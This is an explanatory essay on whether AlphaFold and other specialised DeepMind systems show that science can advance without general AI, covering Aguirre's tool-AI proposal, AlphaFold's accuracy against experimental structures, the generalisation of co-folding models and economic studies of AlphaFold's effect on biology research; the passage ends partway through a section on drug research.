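# Do AlphaFold and other specialised AI systems show that science can advance without general AI?

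## The tool-AI argument and the tests it has to pass

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that stays under human direction because it does not combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Several large companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. Some of their critics argue that specialised tools can provide most of the benefits without it. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), develops this argument into a detailed proposal about what to build and what to forbid.

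Much of the dispute turns on facts about AlphaFold and a handful of similar systems, and following those facts takes a little vocabulary.

### Basic terms

Nearly all modern AI uses neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple connected units arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of each connection. The weights are set by a training algorithm, not by hand. Over a huge number of rounds, the algorithm feeds the network examples, scores its output and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. In image recognition, for instance, the network assigns a probability to each possible label, and training adjusts the weights to make the right label more probable.

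Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. It suits games and puzzles, where a computer can recognise a win without knowing in advance how to reach it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to produce text and code.

A narrow system is built and trained for one kind of task. A general-purpose model, usually an LLM, can take on many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt. The border between the two is not sharp. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow, alongside chess programs, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks like finding where small molecules bind. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the two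 categories with five degrees of generality. Degrees probably describe AI systems more accurately. Still, AlphaFold predicts molecular structures and cannot write a computer program or plan a clinical trial, so "narrow" fits it well enough.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and reacting to their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". Agency depends on the set-up as much as on the model. The same LLM can answer one question at a time or, with extra software, run a project for hours.

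A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to score and compare systems. A baseline is the older or simpler method that a new system has to beat. For a new weather model, the obvious baseline is the forecast weather agencies already issue.

### The seven systems

DeepMind, a London company that became Google DeepMind in 2023, made all seven of the systems at issue. Three of them make predictions. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. The first version dates from 2018, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented a much stronger second version. GNoME (2023) predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals, and so proposes new materials. GraphCast (2023) forecasts the world's weather up to ten days ahead from the recent state of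 the atmosphere.

The other four look for better algorithms or mathematical constructions. AlphaTensor (2022) uses reinforcement learning to find ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, in fewer steps. AlphaDev (2023) applies a similar method to the short routines that computers use to sort lists. FunSearch (2023) has an LLM write small programs, grades each one with an evaluator (a program that automatically scores a candidate solution) and returns the best to the LLM to improve. AlphaEvolve (2025) works similarly, with stronger LLMs and longer programs. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are hybrid systems that place a general-purpose model inside a fixed search procedure with an evaluator, which makes them awkward examples for an argument that narrow AI is enough.

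### Aguirre's argument

AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", but Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, uses the letters for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A system with only one of these properties is not much of a worry. *Keep the Future Human* gives three examples in its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*: a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable; and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which is superb at one game and easy to control. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre thinks a system that combined all three at or above the level of top human experts could replace people outright,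 and that people could neither predict nor reliably control it. When the essay appeared in March 2025, only humans combined all three.

Aguirre wants governments to keep AI out of that overlap. The proposed measures include strict liability for the makers of systems that enter it and a hard cap on computation, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations for a model. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, so the cap is about five million times what AlphaFold used.

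Aguirre argues that people would give up very little by waiting to build AGI. Physics already has human nuclear physicists, who would do more with better tools, and the same goes for biology and medical research. He grants that cures for diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost", but argues that new medicines are of little use in a society wrecked by AI-driven conflict. He adds that waiting keeps the choice open, because people can still build AGI once someone knows how to make it safe, and almost everyone will then share in the rewards. Those who miss out would include everyone who dies in the meantime of something that faster science would have cured. The chapter doesn't estimate how many people that would be, which depends on how much slower progress would be with tools alone.

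As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The gravest dangers come from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at the same time.
2. AI that lacks at least one of these properties can stay under meaningful human control.
3. AI of that controllable kind can deliver almost everything people want from AI, including faster science and better medicine.
4. The benefits that would arrive late, or not at all, are worth less than the safety gained.

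Therefore people should build tool AI, and should not build AI in the overlap until they can show that it is safe.

Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that works on future technologies, took up the idea in its "Tool AI Pathway", a scenario in which the world settles for powerful but controllable systems. Aguirre restated the case in May 2026 in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that calls for purpose-built tools with human control, liability and outside guardrails.

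Aguirre's claim is weaker and easier to defend than the claim, sometimes made, that AlphaFold proves narrow systems are all anyone needs. Aguirre counts general-purpose models of about human ability as tool AI, provided that people keep control of them, along with combinations of such models and narrow systems. Evidence could therefore refute the stronger claim without refuting Aguirre's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the stronger claim. It treats AlphaFold as the model case and recommends building the best available specialists and then connecting them, though its reasons in that passage are performance and reliability, not the danger of losing control.

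### Six tests

No result from biology or meteorology can show whether the overlap is as dangerous as Aguirre believes, and whether slower cures are worth the safety is partly a question of values. The second and third premises are different. They make claims about what tools can do and whether they remain tools, and the record of the seven systems bears on both. Six questions bring that record to bear:

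1. Does the result hold beyond its own benchmark?
2. Does it change the research that follows?
3. Is enough of science like the problems solved?
4. Do later stages cancel the gain?
5. Do general-purpose systems do much better?
6. Is the system a tool, and does it stay one?

Developers usually base their headline claims on a benchmark that they chose or at least knew well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, where test scores often overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not show whether products made from it are useful. Narrow systems have this problem too, and Aguirre concedes that their narrowness may leave them with weaknesses in unusual cases. Their results therefore have to be checked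 in other ways, such as by trying to make a predicted crystal in a laboratory, or by seeing how well a system forecasts a record heatwave unlike anything in its training data.

An accurate result can still leave science largely unchanged. The usual evidence that AlphaFold changed science is its number of users. In Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika put that number at more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries. This is a very large number for a scientific database, but it comes from AlphaFold's makers and measures only visits to the database. A test of whether research changed would compare scientists who use the predictions with similar scientists who do not, to see whether the users take on different problems or get further with old ones.

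Much of the argument depends on the third question. Aguirre writes that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do the task better. If so, it matters a great deal how much of science consists of such tasks. *NatureBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents drawn from papers in the Nature family of journals, observes that in most scientific uses of AI so far, humans specify the research programme, curate the data and fix the criterion of success, and the AI works as a better instrument within that frame. Not every field can supply all this. According to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), the benefits have so far been concentrated in fields with strong data infrastructure and well-coordinated research communities. Aguirre also offers the self-driving car as a warning,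 because driving looks like a narrow task but doing it safely takes a broad understanding of the world.

Whether later stages cancel the gain is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a ten-year project spends one year working out a protein's structure, a perfect and instant predictor shortens it to nine years. In general, if a share *p* of the total time runs *s* times faster, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at one tenth, even an infinite *s* yields a speed-up of only about 11 per cent, because the rest of the project is the bottleneck. The physician Emilia Javorsky's essay *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer* (2026) discusses the case of cancer. A bottleneck does not automatically count in favour of AGI, though. If a trial takes five years to show whether a drug works, it takes that long whoever designed the drug, so a general system has an advantage only if it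 can also shorten or replace the trial.

Aguirre's third premise, that people would lose little by stopping at tools, implies that going further would not have brought much more. AlphaFold's record, however good, cannot establish this on its own, and general-purpose models have advanced a long way since March 2025. A sharper objection is that the ability to pursue any goal in any field without supervision is both what would let general agents speed up research and what makes them hard to control. If that is right, people cannot get the benefits without the danger. However, when a scientist directs and checks a general-purpose model, the result still counts as the work of tool AI under Aguirre's definition. Only results that people could not have got without high autonomy, generality and capability together count against the argument.

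Finally, the systems have to be tools. Aguirre sets a demanding standard for this. He wants people to be centrally involved in what the system does and to keep the key decisions. Where the system acts on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope, with a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. This is hardly an issue for AlphaFold, which returns a structure when someone submits a sequence, but it is for AlphaEvolve, which Bengio and colleagues list among AI agents. It may also be harder to keep a system a tool than to build it as one, a concern that echoes an older debate about whether tools tend to turn into agents. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reads the successive versions of AlphaFold as part of a wider move from relatively narrow systems towards more universal ones. *Keep the Future Human* admits in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one of the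 three properties tends to raise the others.

### Why AlphaFold alone cannot settle the matter

AlphaFold is the most famous success, but it could not answer all six questions however accurate it was. If every structure it ever predicted were exactly right, that would answer the question about benchmarks for proteins. We still wouldn't know whether biologists did anything new with the structures, how many other problems resemble protein folding, or what a general-purpose model could do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the related point that success at prediction does not amount to scientific autonomy, since a predictor does not necessarily choose the question worth asking or design the experiment that would settle it. That limitation helps Aguirre's case on the question of control but weakens it on the question of how much science tools can do.

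AlphaFold's fame is also a poor guide to how often the approach succeeds, because people cite AlphaFold for having worked and rarely cite the narrow systems that led nowhere. Six more cases help somewhat, but they all come from one unusually well-funded laboratory that was free to choose its problems. Failures are also limited evidence. If chemists cannot make GNoME's crystals, or find no use for them, that weakens GNoME's headline claim but not AlphaFold's.

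## Checking AlphaFold's predicted protein structures against experiments

A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the order of the amino acids has become cheap, but finding the shape is still expensive. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Jumper and colleagues reported that a single structure could take months or years. When they wrote, in 2021, biologists had structures for about 100,000 distinct proteins and sequences for billions.

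The "protein folding problem" loosely refers to several questions, including what shape a protein chain ends up in and how it gets there. AlphaFold predicts the final shape and does not model how the chain folds. Researchers had been trying to predict that shape for more than fifty years. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, which takes an impractical amount of computation even for moderate-sized proteins. Others looked for clues in a protein's evolutionary history, and AlphaFold 2 owes most to their work.

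### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a structure

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and searches several databases for related proteins. One of these databases covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The software lines up the related sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. It can also use the structure of a close relative if laboratories have already solved it.

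Biologists call this table a multiple sequence alignment, and it holds indirect evidence about shape. Suppose the 20th and 85th amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses one charge makes them repel, which may spoil the fold. A second mutation that reverses the other charge restores the attraction. After enough evolution, most of the related proteins have either the original pair or the reversed pair. Two columns that change together are therefore a sign that the two positions are close together in the folded protein, and enough such pairs reveal much of the fold.

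The largest part of the neural network, the Evoformer, works on this evidence. It keeps two tables, the alignment and a square table with an entry for each pair of residues (amino acids within a chain) that describes how the two relate in space. In each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table affects how the network processes the alignment. The designers also built in some geometry. The distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the network revises each pair's entry using the triangles the pair forms with other residues.

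The structure module then produces coordinates. It represents each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. Neighbouring residues are bonded in a real protein, but the module allows them to separate at this stage because a connected chain would make it hard to correct one part without disturbing the rest. It also calculates the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone and differ between amino acids. A final clean-up with a conventional physics program repairs unrealistic bonds but does not make the structure more accurate.

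AlphaFold then feeds its output back into the same network and refines it, a step called recycling. Jumper and colleagues tracked the intermediate structures over four passes. For one protein, the network found the right fold within a few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure almost to the end.

AlphaFold gives each residue in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The test measures how closely the distances between a residue and the atoms around it match those in the experimental structure. AlphaFold learned to estimate its result on this test during training, when the experimental structures were available. Biologists usually treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and anything below 70 as low.

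DeepMind trained the network on structures released by the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had filled over decades. It then used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. Training took about eleven days.

AlphaFold 2 only returns the coordinates and scores. For a protein of 384 residues, this takes about a minute of computing after the database search.

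### The blind test of 2020

Makers of prediction software can easily overestimate its accuracy if they test it on proteins whose structures they already know. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994, is meant to prevent this. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers collect sequences whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Competing groups have three weeks to submit predictions. The targets are harder on average than a random newly archived structure.

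The fourteenth round, CASP14, ran from May to July 2020 and drew 146 entries. To compare AlphaFold 2 with its rivals, Jumper and colleagues laid each predicted backbone over the experimental one, set aside the 5 per cent of residues that fitted worst, and calculated the root-mean-square deviation of the rest:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

Here *d* is the distance between a residue's predicted and experimental positions, and *N* is the number of residues. Across 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit), AlphaFold 2 had a median deviation of 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With side chains included, the median was 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best group.

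CASP ranks groups by a different measure, GDT_TS. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the percentages of backbone atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4 out of 100, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. A prediction with that score must have at least about 70 per cent of its backbone atoms within 1 Å. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the second-best models stayed below 60. While the groups were still anonymous, Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, remarked that this one had either cheated or was close to solving the problem.

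AlphaFold's predictions were also accurate outside the competition. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a median deviation of 1.46 Å. This is higher than in the competition partly because it covers whole chains, where a small error in how two domains fit together shifts many atoms.

At the close of CASP14, John Moult said that structure prediction was now solved for single protein chains. This claim is much narrower than "AI has solved protein folding", but whether it is true still depends on how much error is acceptable in a predicted structure.

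### How large the errors are

A crystallography experiment produces a three-dimensional map of electron density, and a researcher fits a model of the protein's atoms into it. These models contain mistakes, and some scientists suggested that AlphaFold might be right where it disagreed with a published model. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this against 102 good-quality maps that they had computed without the published models. They had used AlphaFold predictions to compute the maps, so any bias in them probably favoured AlphaFold.

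The published models still fitted much better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their average correlation with the maps was 0.86, against 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. Part of the gap came from gradual distortion across the whole molecule, and warping the predictions to remove it raised the correlation to 0.67.

Protein flexibility explains some, but not all, of the disagreement between AlphaFold's predictions and experimental models. Because proteins flex, even a good prediction might not match a particular crystal exactly. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared 926 pairs of experimental structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different arrangements. The structures in a pair typically differed by 0.6 Å, whereas AlphaFold's predictions differed from the experimental models by 1.0 Å.

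Side chains matter most to drug designers because they line the pockets where drugs bind. Among residues with a confidence score of at least 70, a fifth of AlphaFold's side chains pointed in a clearly different direction from those in the published model, and 7 per cent contradicted the experimental data. Between paired crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Among the residues that the original publications had singled out for discussion, 7 per cent of AlphaFold's side chains also contradicted the data.

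The same study measured how error varies with the confidence score:

| Confidence score (pLDDT) | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: same protein, different crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Suppose a biologist has a predicted structure for a protein of 300 residues. 200 residues score above 90, 40 score between 70 and 80, and the remaining 60, at one end of the chain, score below 70. From the table, we would expect about 20 residues in the best group to be off by more than 2 Å, along with 13 in the middle group and 46 in the worst. The biologist should ignore the predicted shape of the low-scoring end. The rest is accurate enough to identify the protein's family, since distant relatives often differ by 2 or 3 Å.

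Suppose a chemist wants to fit a drug into a pocket lined by ten residues, all with scores above 90. Each has a 90 per cent chance of lying within 2 Å of its true position. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten do would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. In practice errors cluster, because a misplaced loop displaces its neighbouring residues too, so the true figure lies between 35 and 90 per cent. This uncertainty is a reason to get an experimental structure before spending much money on the pocket. The score also measures only local accuracy, so two domains can each score 95 while sitting at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate of that error, called the predicted aligned error.

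The rates for low scores are rough, because 86 per cent of the residues in the study scored above 90. Across all human proteins, only 36 per cent of residues score above 90, and 42 per cent score below 70. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, DeepMind's companion paper of 2021, compared the scores with measured accuracy on about 10,000 chains kept out of training and found them well calibrated on average.

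But some evidence suggests that AlphaFold's predictions can be more accurate than experimental structures. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures proteins in solution instead of in a crystal, and *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes two CASP14 targets for which AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the NMR data at least as well as the experimenters' own model. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* reports that predictions have also exposed errors in published structures where the researcher had placed amino acids a few positions out of sequence in the experimental density map.

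Crystallography provides a further check on the predictions. To turn X-ray measurements into a map, crystallographers often need a starting model that closely resembles the protein, and a poor one usually fails. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models in cases where every model available from the archive had failed, so the predictions were close to the true structures even for proteins unlike those that laboratories had already solved. For well-folded single chains with many relatives, the headline claim of 2020 holds up well, though a careful experiment is still about twice as precise.

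### What a single structure leaves out

Many proteins contain stretches that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 draws these as long, loose ribbons with low confidence scores, and they account for much of the low-confidence portion of human proteins. An experiment would often show no clear structure there either, so it would be unfair to count that whole portion as failure.

AlphaFold 2 is weak on proteins with few known relatives. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. AlphaFold 2 also does badly on chains whose shape depends mainly on contact with different partner chains, because it models only one chain at a time.

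Some proteins work by moving. An enzyme may close around its target, and a channel in a cell membrane opens and shuts. AlphaFold 2 is designed to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is usually only one of several shapes the protein takes. For one NMR target at CASP14, a protein that moves a great deal, the prediction fitted the data worse than the experimenters' model did.

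The predictions also contain no drugs, metal ions or other bound molecules. AlphaFold 2 sometimes arranges a binding site as if the missing molecule were present, so a user may be looking at the bound form of a protein without knowing it. At CASP14, for example, it correctly placed the side chains around a zinc atom without including the zinc.

AlphaFold 2 also has difficulty with mutations. Many inherited diseases come from a change to a single amino acid. Such a change barely alters the alignment, so AlphaFold 2 tends to predict nearly the same structure whether the mutation is harmless or severely damaging.

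### AlphaFold 3 and the drug-design models

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including drugs, which earlier predictions had left out. Biologists call a small molecule that binds to a protein a ligand, and they call predicting the structure of the two together co-folding.

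The new version relies less on the alignment and replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module, the pairformer. The model produces coordinates by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, it learns to recover atomic positions after random noise has been added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, so a different random start can give a different answer. Diffusion introduced a new kind of error, in which the model predicts ordered structure where the real protein has none. The developers reduced this error by training on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, in which such regions appear as loose ribbons.

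Running AlphaFold 3 many times does not reveal how a protein moves. Cereblon, the protein that thalidomide binds, is open when empty, and experimenters have seen it closed only with a ligand attached. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape with or without a ligand. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) found that Boltz-2, a more recent open-source model, also does not learn a protein's range of shapes well.

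AlphaFold 3 also fails to respond properly to mutations in a ligand's binding site. Masters and colleagues altered the site, sometimes by removing the side chains that hold the ligand and sometimes by filling the pocket so that the ligand no longer fit. According to *Beyond rigid docking*, AlphaFold 3 still placed the ligand in almost the same position, often with high confidence, whereas a model that had learned the physics of binding would have moved it.

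These failures contrast with AlphaFold 3's benchmark results. Abramson and colleagues tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures, and counted a prediction as correct if the ligand lay within 2 Å of its true position. AlphaFold 3 easily beat Vina, a standard program for docking (fitting a ligand into a given protein structure), even though Vina was given the protein's experimental structure. On a revised version of the benchmark, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 80.5 per cent of the time, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

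The developers had trained a special version of AlphaFold 3 on data that predated the test structures, but a new structure can still closely resemble an old one. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, calculated that 87 per cent of the PoseBusters complexes have a close counterpart in the training data, with a similar ligand bound in a similar way in a similar pocket. They assembled a larger test, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes released after the training cut-off and sorted them by their similarity to the training data. The success rates of AlphaFold 3 and three comparable models fell steadily as that similarity decreased.

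Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures than its predecessor, over 25,000 additional entries, but generalised no better. The researchers also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar known complex. For familiar complexes this came close to AlphaFold 3, although they used the true answer to help choose which complex to copy, and nobody would have that answer in practice. A public contest on antiviral drugs gave a comparable result. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several co-folding entries exceeded 80 per cent, while a baseline built on known ligand positions reached about 70.

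The best evidence on the other side comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), which compared predictions with hundreds of previously undisclosed experimental structures of Mac1, a coronavirus protein, with different ligands attached. On the 489 clearest structures, AlphaFold 3 and the similar model Chai-1 placed about 70 per cent of the ligands correctly, against 53 per cent for Boltz-2 and 40 per cent for a docking program. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands that were chemically unlike anything in its training data.

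I think the two studies are compatible, because they measure novelty differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical make-up, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in the pocket, and a chemically new molecule can sit there much as a known one does. Mac1 was not a new protein either, since up to 326 structures of it from the same laboratory were public before the training cut-offs. When a ligand forced the protein into an unusual shape, AlphaFold 3 mostly failed to predict that shape. In 20 cases a loop swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings.

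A chemist also needs to know how strongly a ligand binds, and a well-placed ligand may still bind weakly. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, estimates binding strength as well as structure. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), its training data included 1.2 million measured values. The model's estimates tracked the measured potency of the Mac1 ligands better than docking scores or AlphaFold 3's confidence did. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that how accurately a co-folding model predicted binding strength depended on its familiarity with the protein's family, not with the ligand.

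In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3. The company acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on structures unlike its training data, the problem that Škrinjar and colleagues had identified. It reported that IsoDDE raised accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses from about 23 to 50 per cent. This is a large improvement from another specialised system, though half of the hardest cases are still wrong.

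Outsiders cannot check much of this because Isomorphic has kept its system, IsoDDE, private, according to Scientific American. Open models are catching up. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes OpenDDE, which predicted 66 per cent of the interfaces acceptably in a set of 164 new complexes of antibodies and their targets. The next best open model reached 51 per cent and Chai-1 17 per cent. When the researchers chose the best of OpenDDE's several attempts by comparing them with the known structures, the figure rose to 80 per cent, so the model sometimes produces an acceptable structure but ranks a worse one first. The paper's abstract describes OpenDDE as level with IsoDDE, but a comparison later in the paper still shows a gap.

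Isomorphic says that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the cost. *STORM* (2026), which presents a rival model, objects that nobody can compare IsoDDE fairly with other methods, because its higher scores may simply reflect different training data.

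## How AlphaFold changed the research that biologists do

In July 2021 DeepMind put about 365,000 of AlphaFold 2's predictions, covering almost every human protein, in a free online database. A year later the database held more than 200 million. Economists and other researchers have since tried to measure whether the predictions changed what biologists study and how much they produce. They have studied AlphaFold 2, which has been in use longer than AlphaFold 3.

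### How to measure a tool's effect on a science

The number of people who use AlphaFold does not measure whether research changed. Comparing research before and after AlphaFold's release is not much better, because laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at about the same time, and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, was still improving. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because the scientists who adopt a new tool first may already have been the most productive.

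A method called difference-in-differences avoids some of this difficulty. It compares the change in a group that the tool affected with the change in a group that it hardly affected. AlphaFold suits the method well because laboratories had already solved the structures of some proteins by 2021, so biologists learned little new from AlphaFold's predictions for them. For many other proteins, the prediction was the first good structure anyone had.

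Here is a small example with invented numbers of papers per year:

| Invented figures | Before AlphaFold | After AlphaFold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with a known structure | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Proteins without one | 100 | 108 | 1.08 |

Research in the second row rose by 8 per cent, while research on the other proteins fell by 10 per cent. Whatever caused that fall probably affected both groups, so without AlphaFold we would have expected 90 papers in the second row rather than 108. The estimated effect is therefore 108 / 90 = 1.2, a rise of 20 per cent. We use ratios because the groups differ so much in size. Subtracting would imply that the second group should have lost 100 papers, which is all it had.

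The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same proportion without AlphaFold. Nobody can observe that directly, though researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar proportions in earlier years.

The method also measures the change in the second group relative to the first. Suppose biologists published 1,000 papers a year in the first group and 100 in the second, then moved 20 from the first to the second. The counts would become 980 and 120, and the estimated effect would be (120 / 100) / (980 / 1,000), or a rise of 22 per cent, although the total had not changed. Difference-in-differences is therefore good at detecting a change in the direction of research, much better than it is at detecting a change in the total.

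### Experiments carried on

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories did not stop solving structures that AlphaFold could predict, even though an experimental structure can cost $100,000 or more and a prediction is free. The two economists counted 61,638 experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and proteins of the COVID-19 virus. The rate of deposits stayed level or rose slightly after July 2021.

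Over 60 per cent of the structures near the end of the period came from data that researchers had collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. They also did not move in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins that laboratories chose to solve fell by only about one point out of 100.

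One possible reason is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing what they trained for, even where it adds little. Another is that a prediction does not replace an experiment, which can show a protein's shape with a particular drug attached or at a particular acidity. Hill and Stein lean towards the second because *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

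Distrust also plays a part. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a hostile essay by the Genuine Intelligence Project of AAUP-NC, a branch of the American Association of University Professors, quotes a survey of structural biologists from another version of Hill and Stein's paper. Only 6 per cent said they always or mostly trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, while 71 per cent said they never did or usually didn't.

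AlphaFold changed the experiments that it was supposed to make unnecessary. Crystallographers now often use predictions as the starting model for molecular replacement, the technique that most of them use. Among crystal structures with no detectable resemblance to an earlier one, the share solved by molecular replacement rose from just under 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. By early 2024, crystallographers who used the technique on a protein without a similar solved structure started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time, compared with about 10 per cent of the time for other proteins.

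### More research on neglected proteins

Most biologists who use protein structures study what a protein does in the cell, when cells produce it, or how it contributes to a disease, and do not determine structures themselves. To see whether AlphaFold's predictions affected their research, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database in which trained biologists link papers to the proteins described in them. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers that reported structures. Only 8 per cent of the proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release.

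Before the release, research on the two groups moved roughly in parallel. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by an average of 16 to 25 per cent relative to the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase had reached 35 to 40 per cent. The essay quotes a slightly higher average, 23 to 32 per cent, from the other version of the paper. Papers on protein function increased first, followed from about 2023 by papers on disease, gene expression and interactions between proteins.

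One of the papers in the data came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. The group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. The prediction led the researchers to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, but they needed experiments to confirm it.

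The 16 to 25 per cent rise for unsolved proteins is relative to solved ones. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the number of papers per protein in SwissProt fell after 2021 in both groups, by about 39 per cent for solved proteins and 29 per cent for unsolved ones. SwissProt's curators take time to add new papers, which may explain much of the fall, but these data still cannot show that biologists did more research overall.

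By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers about solved ones, which is consistent with AlphaFold having caused the rise. But only about 2 per cent of all the protein papers cited it, which is very few to account for a rise of this size. Either many biologists use the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suggest, or something else contributed. The estimate also shrinks to between 7 and 17 per cent if a protein counts as solved whenever a fairly distant relative has a known structure, though it remains statistically significant.

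### No visible rise in early drug research

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so an early step in finding a drug is to test many compounds against the target protein and see which have an effect. ChEMBL, a public database, collects the results of such tests from papers and patents. If predicted structures let researchers pursue new drug targets, tests on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved should have become more common.

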